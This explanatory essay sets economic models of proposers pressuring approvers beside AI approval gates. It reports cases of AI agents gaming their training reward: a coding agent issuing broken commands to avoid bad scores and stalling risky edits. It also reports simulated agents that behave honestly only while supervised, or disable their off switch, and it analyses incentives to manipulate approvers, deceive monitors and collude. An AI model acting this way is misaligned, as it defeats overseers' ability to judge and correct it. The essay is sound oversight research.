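# Pressure on approvers when others profit from a yes, and what it means for AI oversight

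## Proposers, approvers and what each is paid for

At many banks, one employee proposes a risky mortgage and another decides whether the bank will make the loan. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) describes one such application at a major European bank. The applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishing. The application left out the cost of the work, the applicants' income could not cover any extra expense, and nothing suggested that they were willing or able to do the repairs themselves. The loan officer's pay rose with the volume of lending. The credit officer who reviewed the application (Berg's term is "risk manager") had a fixed salary and rejected the application.

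The same arrangement exists wherever one party gains only if another says yes. A company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in steps and acts on files or other software, may need a person's permission before it runs a command. The *proposer* puts forward an action and gains if the answer is yes. The *approver* is the person, body or program whose consent the action needs. An *approval gate* is a rule that the action may not go ahead until the approver consents.

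Banks deliberately set the two sides against each other. In Berg's account, the loan officer stresses the reasons to lend, while the credit officer, whose department takes the blame if too many borrowers default, stresses the reasons not to. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar division at six Swiss banks, where loan officers' pay and promotion depend partly on how much they lend, and credit officers' prospects depend indirectly on the quality of the loans. Approvers on a fixed salary can still be under pressure to say yes. Berg's credit officers worked under an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80 percent.

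### The claim in three conditions

A proposer who wants a yes can improve the proposal or try to influence the person who judges it. Paul Milgrom argued in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) that where managers have discretion, employees affected by their decisions will waste time trying to influence them. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting losses "influence costs". Their definition covers people's attempts to sway a decision for private benefit, the harm when they succeed, and whatever the organisation does to limit those attempts. An approval step can therefore create influence costs even if the approver never gives way.

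The claim under examination is narrower. It is that a proposer will tend to work on the approver instead of the proposal when three conditions hold:

1. The proposer's reward depends on approval.
2. Something other than the merits of the proposal can sway the approver.
3. Swaying the approver costs the proposer less than improving the proposal.

Suppose, for example, that a yes is worth 1,000 euros to a loan officer, who can raise the chance of a yes from 50 to 70 percent either by getting the applicants to budget for repairs or by leaving the repairs out of the file. Either method is worth 200 euros to the officer. If the honest method takes 150 euros' worth of the officer's time and the omission costs 50 euros, counting the risk of discovery, an officer who cares only about pay will omit the repairs. Stricter checks that raise the cost of the omission to 180 euros make the honest method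 the better choice. But if the honest method costs 300 euros, stricter checks can only stop the omission, because improving the loan would still cost the officer more than it's worth.

Employers usually create the first condition by choosing to pay by volume. The third is harder to judge from outside because it varies from one proposal to the next. A sound loan needs no help, and a hopeless one may be beyond it, so the temptation should be strongest for proposals that would fail without help but could pass with it. Even where all three conditions hold, the claim covers only what the proposer tries. The approval step may still work, as it did at Berg's bank, where involving credit officers cut default rates by more than half.

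### Pressure, shading, bypass and capture

*Pressure* means making refusal worse for the approver, or consent more rewarding, without improving the proposal. Milgrom and Roberts discuss an example from the diamond trade. Around 1980 the selling arm of De Beers, which supplied at least 80 percent of the world market, offered each invited buyer a box of stones at a fixed price, sometimes several million pounds. Buyers could inspect the stones for as long as they liked, but De Beers stopped inviting those who refused a box, and refusals were extremely rare. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that the practice may be efficient because it spares both sides from haggling over every stone. Pressure in this sense is therefore not always harmful. The diamond buyers were deciding about their own money, whereas a credit officer's refusal protects other people's money, so any harm from pressure on the officer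 falls on people who are not party to the exchange.

*Shading* is slanting the information given to the approver so that the proposal looks better than it is. If the loan officer in Berg's example knew about the repairs and left them out, that was shading. Shading can also be slight. Brown and colleagues estimate that at the Swiss banks, roughly one in five of the credit ratings that needed approval was submitted a notch higher than it would have been if no approval had been required.

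In a *bypass*, the proposer gets the action done without real review. The computer system at the bank Berg studied sent an application to a credit officer only if the borrower's rating was poor enough or the loan was large enough relative to the value of the house. The loan officer entered the figures behind both measures, and so could change them until the application no longer needed anyone else's approval. Berg tracked the successive entries to account for this possibility.

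*Capture* is a lasting state in which the approver serves the proposer's interest, often because the proposer chooses, pays or evaluates the approver. The classic illustration is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. The railroad president was thinking of seeking the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, and Olney advised against it. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, although it contains only one interested observer's prediction.

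Carpenter and Moss also use a stricter definition, under which capture requires intent and action by the regulated industry. The looser definition is better suited to a comparison with AI, because an approver can drift towards the proposer's side without anyone planning it, and because people dispute whether a program can have intentions. Their distinction between strong and weak capture also applies to AI. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or entirely replaced. Under weak capture, which they suspect is fairly common, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave it worth having. An approval gate can be partly compromised in the same way.

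### Honest persuasion and approval fatigue

Proposers also argue for their proposals, and they should. Berg compares loan officers and credit officers to defence attorneys and prosecutors. Each side makes the best case it can, which may improve the decision. Honest persuasion gives the approver true information that bears on the merits, such as a loan officer's report that an applicant has just had a pay rise. If the loan officer reports the rise but keeps quiet about the leaking roof, that is shading. The distinction is less clear when a proposer merely dwells on the good points. A workable test is whether the approver would still have been persuaded after learning everything the proposer knew.

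*Approval fatigue* is a decline in scrutiny caused by repeated requests. Unlike all of these, it can occur even when the proposer isn't trying to achieve anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term in describing a coding agent whose users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. Users approved 97 percent of that agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of pressure, since it may reflect good proposals or tired approvers. Fewer prompts would help a tired approver but not one whose job is at risk.

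### How reward trains an AI agent

An AI agent draws no salary, so the first condition has to be restated for AI. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output. In *reinforcement learning*, the kind of training that matters most here, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The reward is not money, and a high reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did beforehand, whether or not the model wants the reward or knows about it.

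Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the company's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

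0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. Training on this reward should therefore produce a model that stays silent unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of a yes. The model that Cursor trained, using a more complicated reward built on the same idea, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

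That is a good result for everyone concerned. But the reward depends only on *p*, not on whether the code is correct. Anything that raises *p* raises the reward, whether the code is better or only looks better to someone in a hurry.

### Gates that only block and gates that also train

Some approval gates only determine whether an action goes ahead, and the approver's answers don't change the model's weights. With other gates, the developer also uses the approver's decisions as reward in training, so each yes makes whatever the model did to get it slightly more likely in the next version.

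The claim applies most directly to gates whose decisions are used to train the proposer, because the proposer's reward then depends on approval by design. If some habit of phrasing or timing happens to win more approvals, training will strengthen it, even if the model has no plan and no understanding of the approver. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an automated assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. Over time the assistant might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by nudging them towards high ratings, which would amount to capture even though nobody intended it.

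Cursor has seen milder versions in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into reward and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first the company discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer came to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not earn a bad reward. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught both habits and changed the training. Neither habit put pressure on a user. The broken commands come closest to a bypass, since they kept a likely failure from being scored. The two cases show that the third condition can hold in practice, because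 for a time avoiding a bad verdict was easier than doing better work.

Approvers may not know whether accepting an output affects only the task at hand or also helps train a later model. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained models on data from individual subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data can include the outputs users accept and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Business and enterprise customers are exempt, so whether an acceptance can be used in training depends on the account. GitHub has not said that acceptances serve directly as reward.

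In an intermediate case, a gate only blocks actions but is already in place while the model is learning, and the reward comes from the task. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the outcome then depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, rates each action by assuming that the best-rated action will follow it. It ignores overrides, so the trained agent behaves as if the supervisor did not exist. Methods that try out whole policies and keep whichever collects the most reward do take overrides into account. If overrides lower the reward, these methods favour agents that avoid them, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. A gate can therefore give an agent an incentive to evade it even when nobody rewards approval itself.

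Uesato and colleagues observe that when a supervisor scores a proposed action before the agent carries it out, the action cannot have corrupted its own score. This gives approval gates one real advantage, since an agent that would seize control of the scoring system has to ask first. However, a misleading description of the action can still influence the approver's decision, and so can the effects of anything the agent did earlier.

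### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models, such as the proofs of Langlois and Everitt, show what follows from a set of assumptions. An economist can use one to work out when a proposer would slant a report, but not to establish that a particular bank or AI developer meets the assumptions. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments in which researchers change one thing, such as who pays the approver, for a randomly chosen group and change nothing for the others.

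Records of ordinary business cover thousands of decisions made by people with real money at stake, but they are weaker evidence of cause. In the Swiss study, Brown and colleagues had data on twelve banks and dropped six because overriding the computer's rating at those banks triggered a review. Inflated ratings would have been correlated with approval gates there even if the gates had no effect on anyone. The remaining banks with strict gates might still have paid their staff differently from the others, so the researchers repeated the analysis within a single bank.

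Loan files rarely record pressure on approvers, but surveys and official inquiries show how it is applied and what it is like to be under it. Survey respondents may misjudge why a colleague leaned on them, and inquiries mostly follow disasters, so neither is a good guide to how common pressure is. They can also lead readers to blame a bad approval on a proposer who had a motive, when approvers also make bad decisions unaided. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that others could dispute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry strong enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. With an AI agent, intent is the hardest of these to establish, but developers can change the reward, train the model again and see whether the behaviour goes away, which no inquiry into a bank can do.

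## Economic models of a proposer facing a veto

A proposer who thinks about influencing an approver has to weigh the likely gain against the likely cost. Let *R* be the value of approval to the proposer and *d* the amount by which influence raises the chance of a yes. The attempt costs *c* in time, money or favours. With probability *q* someone detects it, and the proposer then pays a penalty *F*. If the proposer cares only about the average outcome, influence pays when

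*Rd* > *c* + *qF*.

If *R* = 100, *d* = 0.2, *c* = 10 and *q* = 0.2, influence brings in 20 on average and costs 10 plus a fifth of the penalty. With no penalty, the proposer gains 10 on average. A penalty of 50 reduces that gain to zero, so any larger penalty deters influence. In general, the penalty must exceed (*Rd* − *c*)/*q* to deter it.

The necessary penalty grows faster than the stakes. If *R* doubles to 200, the penalty triples to 150, because the attempt still costs the same. With *R* at 100, halving the chance of detection doubles the penalty to 100. But if the approver becomes half as easy to sway, so that *d* falls to 0.1, the attempt brings in only the 10 it costs, and the employer needs no penalty. The inequality compares influence only with doing nothing. Even when influence pays, a proposer will improve the proposal instead if that pays better.

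Lobbying a decision-maker can waste money even when it doesn't change the decision. Suppose two divisions of a company each spend 10 on lobbying head office for the same budget, and their efforts cancel out. Head office makes the decision it would have made anyway, and the company is 20 poorer. Milgrom attributed this waste to employment contracts, which rarely compensate people for decisions that go against them after they join. Employees who can't easily change jobs therefore try to influence those decisions. Milgrom's remedy is to give managers less discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to staff but little to the organisation.

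In a second paper from 1988, Milgrom and Roberts compared three remedies. An organisation can restrict access to its decision makers, change its criteria to favour people who do well at productive work, or use pay to steer people's effort. They concluded that an efficient organisation uses pay only as a last resort. In the inequality, restricting access raises *c* and removing discretion lowers *d*. But an approver without discretion can't act on good information that the rules don't cover.

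### What refusing costs the approver

How easily a proposer can sway an approver depends partly on what the approver would lose by refusing. Let *B* be the value of the future business that the proposer brings, and *m* the amount by which a refusal raises the chance of losing it. If the approver passes a bad proposal, it comes to light with probability *s* and costs the approver *H* in fines, damages or reputation. An approver who cares only about money will pass a bad proposal when

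*mB* > *sH*.

If the business is worth 200 and a refusal raises the chance of losing it by *m* = 0.3, refusing costs 60 on average. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the approver refuses only if exposure would cost more than 600, three times the value of the business. A client who credibly threatens to leave, raising *m* to 0.6, doubles that threshold to 1,200. This is pressure in the sense defined earlier, because the threat doesn't improve the proposal. Professional conscience makes refusal more likely by adding to the cost of saying yes.

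An approver whose income the proposer can't affect has no business to lose, so *B* is zero. But an approver on a fixed salary can still be worse off for refusing, as the informal acceptance quota for Berg's credit officers shows.

A fixed salary also leaves the approver open to side deals. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses these using a model with an owner, a worker and a supervisor between them. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker wants to hide from the owner, and can either hand it over or claim to have found nothing. Suppose silence is worth 100 to the worker and the owner pays the supervisor 60 for the proof. Any side payment between 60 and 100 then leaves both better off. If the owner pays nothing for proof, almost any favour is enough to buy the supervisor's silence. The owner can prevent the deal by paying 100, or less if side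 payments are hard to make. For instance, if keeping a bribe secret uses up a quarter of it, the supervisor would receive only 75 of the worker's 100, so a reward of 75 is enough.

### Slanted reports and the approver's discount

Proposers may not need threats or bribes, because they often supply the information on which the approver decides. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case in which lying carries no penalty and the receiver can't check the sender's report. They proved that the sender will in effect disclose only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem stands.

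A standard example shows why exact reports are unreliable. Suppose a firm's creditworthiness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bank wants to lend an amount equal to the firm's creditworthiness, and the loan officer always wants to lend 0.1 more. If the bank believed exact figures, the officer would add 0.1 to every one. But two grades can work, with "low" for firms below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The bank lends the average for each grade, which is 0.15 or 0.65. For a firm at exactly 0.3, the officer wants a loan of 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, and for any weaker firm the officer prefers the smaller loan. When the officer and the bank differ by 0.1, no system with more than two grades can work. A gap of 0.04 allows four grades, and a gap of 0.25 or more allows no useful communication at all.

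Approvers usually have to say yes or no, and slanted advice can be surprisingly useful when they do. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models this case, with mortgage lending as its first example. Suppose 40 percent of applications are good. A good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses it 1, so a bank that knew nothing more would refuse them all. The loan officer sees a signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good loans. With the simplest signal in the paper, the bank would want to lend whenever the signal was at least 0.6. An officer who shares the bank's gains and losses but earns an extra 0.5 on each good loan recommends lending whenever the signal is at least 0.5.

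If the bank follows this advice, it accepts 25 percent of bad loans instead of 16 percent, but it turns down only 25 percent of good ones instead of 36 percent. Its average profit per application falls from 0.16 to 0.15. Refusing everyone would earn nothing, so the bank does best to follow advice it knows is slanted. It would do better to ignore the officer only if the officer's extra gain exceeded 5, and it would then lose all the good loans as well. This result depends heavily on the officer sharing the losses. An officer paid only for volume, who loses nothing when a loan goes bad, would recommend every application, making the recommendation worthless.

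In practice, senders usually have reasons not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists random audits that lead to penalties, the time it takes to falsify figures, and people's dislike of lying. The first two correspond to *qF* and *c* in the inequality. In Kartik's model almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver, who expects this, marks every claim down. Senders keep exaggerating because the receiver would mark down an honest claim too. If everyone else adds a grade and one officer truthfully reports a 5, the bank will treat that officer's client as a 4. An 8 can't be exaggerated on an eight-grade scale, so officers report both 7s and 8s as 8s, and the approver can't tell them apart. Strengthening these deterrents reduces both the exaggeration and the bunching at the top.

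The receiver in this model is not systematically fooled, provided they know how strongly the sender wants a yes and how much the sender loses by lying. The losses come from the effort that goes into exaggerating and from the receiver's inability to tell the best cases apart. Kartik also discusses other economists' models in which some receivers take reports at face value and exaggeration misleads them. At the Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, credit officers reversed only part of the inflation in the ratings they received.

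Discounting the proposer's reports doesn't help if the proposer has already chosen the wrong project. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) examined an adviser who agrees with the approver about which project is best, but gives no weight to what the approver could gain by choosing none of them. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser favours projects that look better to the approver, sometimes even when another project would be better for both. The risk of refusal is enough to cause this, even if nobody is greedy. For example, a researcher might propose a safe study with an obvious payoff and keep quiet about a more valuable one that is harder to defend.

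### Formal and real authority

An approver can lose control of decisions by being too busy. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then chooses their own favourite. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e*. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior approves the subordinate's favourite, which may not be the best project but is on average better than doing nothing or choosing blindly.

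Let *B* now stand for what the superior's own favourite earns the superior, and let the subordinate's favourite earn a fraction *α* of that. Before counting the cost of investigating, the superior's average return is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

But *e* depends on *E*, because a subordinate who expects the superior to overrule the choice has less reason to investigate. Suppose for simplicity that *e* equals 1 − *E*, and that *B* is 100. If the two sides' interests are close, with *α* at 0.9, investigating successfully half the time lowers the superior's payoff from 90, with no investigation, to 50 + 22.5 = 72.5. If *α* is only 0.3, the same amount of checking raises the payoff from 30 to 57.5.

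Overload and short deadlines both reduce *E*. The superior then approves many poor projects unread, although subordinates show more initiative. Aghion and Tirole argue that in a sense the best-designed organisations always keep their superiors overloaded. That may suit a company whose divisions broadly want what head office wants, but it would be a bad way to run a credit department.

In their model, subordinates also have a reason to withhold information. Suppose the subordinate starts with information that would make the superior's investigation easier. Let *β* be the share of their best outcome that the subordinate still gets when the superior's favourite project goes ahead, and *e* the subordinate's chance of finding their own favourite project. The subordinate gains from sharing the information only if *β* exceeds *e*. If *β* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, the subordinate does better to keep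 quiet. If the subordinate had the final say, a better-informed superior would be no threat and could be useful. So when interests diverge widely, the superior's right to overrule can reduce how much the subordinate shares.

### Opposed incentives

Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole took a more favourable view of divided roles in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose there may be evidence both for and against a loan, and the bank can reward its staff only for the decision, not for how hard they looked. An employee assigned to search both sides will be reluctant to finish the job. Once the employee has found a strong argument for the loan, there is nothing to gain from finding an equally strong one against it, since the two cancel out. If there are two employees, one who earns more if the bank lends and one who earns more if it refuses, each has a reason to search and to point out what the other has left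 out.

Opposed incentives can therefore improve decisions even though neither side is impartial. Berg treats the drop in default rates at the European bank as strong support for this theory. Berg contrasts the theory with experiments by Falk and Kosfeld, which suggest that people put in less effort when they see monitoring as an attempt to control them. The bank's results don't fit that prediction.

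The advocacy model works only if someone gains from a refusal, or at least suffers from a bad approval. An auditor who would lose the client by refusing has little reason to look for objections. The organisation then has two people arguing for a yes, which is worse than having only one and knowing that nobody is arguing the other side.

### Evidence that the proposer pays for

In many approval processes, the proposer must first gather the evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) considers a drug company that runs costly clinical trials to persuade a regulator. The company gains from any approval, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result and update their shared estimate of the chance that the drug is good. The company keeps testing until the estimate is high enough for approval or so low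 that more trials aren't worth the money.

Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 3 from approving a bad one. It is then indifferent between approving and refusing a drug that has a 75 percent chance of being good. Suppose also that the estimate starts at 50 percent, trials are free, and the company can apply only once. The company stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches 75 percent. With unlimited testing, every good drug and one in three bad drugs reach that threshold. The regulator approves two-thirds of all drugs, and a quarter of those are bad, so its average gain is zero, the same as if it had refused them all. The company achieves this by choosing when to stop testing, without lying to or pressuring anyone.

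If the regulator can send the company back for more evidence, it insists on a higher standard than 75 percent, because it doesn't pay for the trials. But a higher standard makes testing less attractive to the company, which gives up sooner on drugs with poor early results, including some that work. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance therefore sets a lower one than it would otherwise insist on, to keep the company testing, and both sides gain.

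Henry and Ottaviani see these arrangements in the history of American drug regulation. In the early 20th century, companies could essentially market a drug when they chose and leave doctors and patients to judge it. After a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 106 people, Congress created a formal approval process in 1938, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more data. The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, helped lead to standards fixed before research begins.

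If research is free and delay is harmless, a standard fixed in advance leads to full information and no mistakes. Once research is costly or delay matters, society may do better if the company applies once and the regulator decides using the evidence available. A demanding regulator then causes companies to abandon too many good drugs, and also ignores what they gain from approval.

Henry and Ottaviani describe an extension by the economist Andrew McClellan in which the regulator's best policy is to keep its initial standard while the evidence looks promising and lower it when the results turn bad, so that the company doesn't give up. An outside observer might suspect capture, even though the regulator in this model is serving only its own interest.

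### Why the models disagree about a veto

Much of the disagreement comes from how far apart the two sides' interests are, and from whether a veto changes which proposals people make. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than handing over the decision, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007) reached the opposite conclusion for a setting in which a veto makes the subordinate drop poor proposals that would otherwise have gone ahead. If such proposals are common enough, a veto is better whatever the size of the conflict. A veto that works this way may rarely be used, because a loan officer doesn't submit a hopeless application that she knows will be refused. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that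 an approval step is useless.

The approver's own knowledge also matters. Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the approver knows nothing independently and the proposer's bias is small, asking for a recommendation leads to the same decisions as letting the proposer decide. An approver with some information of their own does better to keep the decision and ask for advice. Garfagnini and colleagues find that this also works better than requiring both to vote yes. When a second person has to agree, the first has less reason to be careful, since their yes no longer settles the matter. This is an objection to adding signatures to a form, though it assumes that the approver uses the advice well.

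Aghion and Tirole's warning about initiative applies when nobody knows in advance which project is good. When everyone knows what the wrong action would be, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, they argue that more checking unambiguously improves behaviour. An employer can therefore check expense claims strictly and leave product ideas alone without being inconsistent.

A veto may help one party while reducing the combined welfare of all parties. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, having more power over the application never makes the regulator worse off. Their case for a weaker veto depends on adding the company's profits and research costs to the regulator's gains and losses. Someone who thinks drug approval should serve only patients can accept their mathematics and still prefer the stronger veto.

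### When influence doesn't pay

The claim that proposers will work on the approver instead of the proposal fails most clearly when *d* is zero, because a proposer has no reason to spend resources on unsupported assurances that the approver rightly ignores. The claim fails only partly when the approver uses a report but correctly discounts it. In Kartik's model, proposers keep exaggerating because the approver expects it, so the approver is not misled on average, but the resources spent on exaggeration are still wasted. Discounting also does not help when the approver knows the proposal is bad and passes it to keep the client.

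Cheap verification does more to deter false claims. In the opening example, certain detection would cut the necessary penalty from 50 to 10. A check before the decision also reduces *d*. If it exposes nine false claims in ten, so that *d* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the attempt brings in 2 and costs 10, and no penalty is necessary. A check afterwards works only through *q* and *F*, so somebody must be willing to impose the penalty. The backchecks that researchers carried out on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, were of this kind.

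When proposers can withhold facts but can't lie about them, withholding them can itself be informative. Suppose a credit officer knows that every loan officer has an estimate of repair costs and could attach it to the file. If the estimate is missing, the credit officer assumes the worst. The loan officer with the cheapest repairs therefore attaches the estimate, which makes the remaining files without estimates look worse, so the next cheapest follows, and so on until only the loan officer with the most expensive repairs has nothing to gain by disclosing. The argument depends on the credit officer knowing that the estimate exists. A loan officer who may never have asked about the roof can leave out the estimate without giving anything away.

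The claim also fails when the company can influence the regulator only through true, public evidence, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model. The company can then raise its chance of approval only by finding out more about the drug, and it can't make the regulator more optimistic on average. In the example with free trials, the estimate rises from 50 to 75 percent in two-thirds of cases and falls to zero in the rest, so the average is still 50 percent. Henry and Ottaviani note that the same outcomes follow even if the company sees the results privately and can prove whatever it chooses to disclose, but only if the regulator can observe how long the research went on. Otherwise the company could run more trials than it admits to and leave out the bad ones.

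## Why a trained AI agent can acquire a reason to influence its approver

In the economic models, the proposer starts out wanting a yes. Training can push an AI model to influence its approver even if the model has no such wish, when doing so earns more reward than doing better work. Whether this happens depends on how the approver's judgement connects the model's action to its reward.

### Paths from action to reward

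Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such connections with a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram contains a decision, the reward and the relevant things in between, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For a coding agent that earns reward when a person accepts its proposal, the main path is

proposal → approver's judgement → acceptance → reward.

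The proposal also determines how good the code is, but quality affects this reward only through what the approver makes of it.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on something if influencing that thing alone would change the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if its code is accepted, and a more flattering description would raise the chance of acceptance from 60 to 70 percent without changing the code. Influencing the approver's judgement would then raise the expected reward by 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the reward. The approver's judgement is on such a path because the agent's description affects the judgement, which in turn affects the reward.

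There can be an incentive only if the diagram contains a path, whatever the numbers. A path means that some set of numbers would create an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The diagram also doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, since an agent can also change the approver's judgement by writing better code. Which method training favours depends on how easy each is to learn and how much reward it earns.

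An AI agent can acquire an incentive to influence its approver even when the approver can only block actions. The agent's proposal then affects its reward indirectly, because the approver judges the proposal and decides whether to permit the actions the agent needs to finish the task and earn the reward.

Developers can sometimes design an agent's reward so that influencing people doesn't increase it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can increase its reward by changing users' opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. If developers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer helps it. The model must use the user's preferences from before the program influenced them, or the incentive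 returns.

An AI agent can still gain reward by influencing its approver when the approver has an assistant. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a second AI system that points out faults in the first one's work. Its advice may make the approver harder to fool, but the approver's judgement still determines the reward, and the first system now has an incentive to deceive the assistant as well. The two systems might also cooperate to mislead the approver if both benefit. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings have a similar weakness, because a model whose reward depends partly on their findings has an incentive to obscure its reasoning.

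### Agents whose actions a supervisor can override

Knowing that a behavior leads to reward is not enough to predict whether an agent will learn it. Langlois and Everitt proved that learning algorithms respond differently to the same overrides, and they also compared four algorithms on a small simulated task. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or for real. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent takes a real action, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

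Langlois and Everitt trained agents 100 times with each algorithm, and each algorithm produced the same behaviour every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
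| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose real work and was honest in both places would average 1.8.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. When the supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the algorithm attributes the loss to "abort", the action that took place. "Exploit" keeps its high estimate, so the agent continues to attempt it. Virtual Sarsa ends up behaving the same way, because it looks ahead to the action that the agent's own policy would pick next, which also leaves out the supervisor.

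Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place. An abort doesn't count against "exploit", but it lowers the estimated value of entering situations where aborts happen. The agent therefore learns to avoid the supervised work without learning to behave better when it does that work.

Evolution strategies evaluate only whole policies, so they can produce an agent that fools its supervisor into approving an exploit by behaving honestly in the simulation.

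Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its poor score, because its open attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong. But an algorithm that ignores interference ignores harmful interference too. In two other simulated tasks, the agents that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later movements erratic, while the agents that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

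Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods rather than any of these four algorithms. If a refusal lowers the reward, these methods penalize the refused request. In this respect they resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning, so we should not expect a language model to ignore its approver just because Q-learning would.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also have a reason to welcome a veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's benefit but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

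Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and stops the action when it would do harm, asking is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, asking is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

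The robot gains nothing from an undeserved yes, because a harmful action is as bad for the robot as for the human. The human's answer is useful to it for the information it contains. The theorem doesn't apply to a coding agent that earns reward for acceptance, because that agent gains from a yes whether the code is good or bad.

Human error weakens the case for asking. If the human gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking in the example is worth 3.5, which still beats acting. But a robot that is 90 percent sure the action is good would get 8 by acting and only 6.5 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

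*σ*²*g* − |*μ*|*p*,

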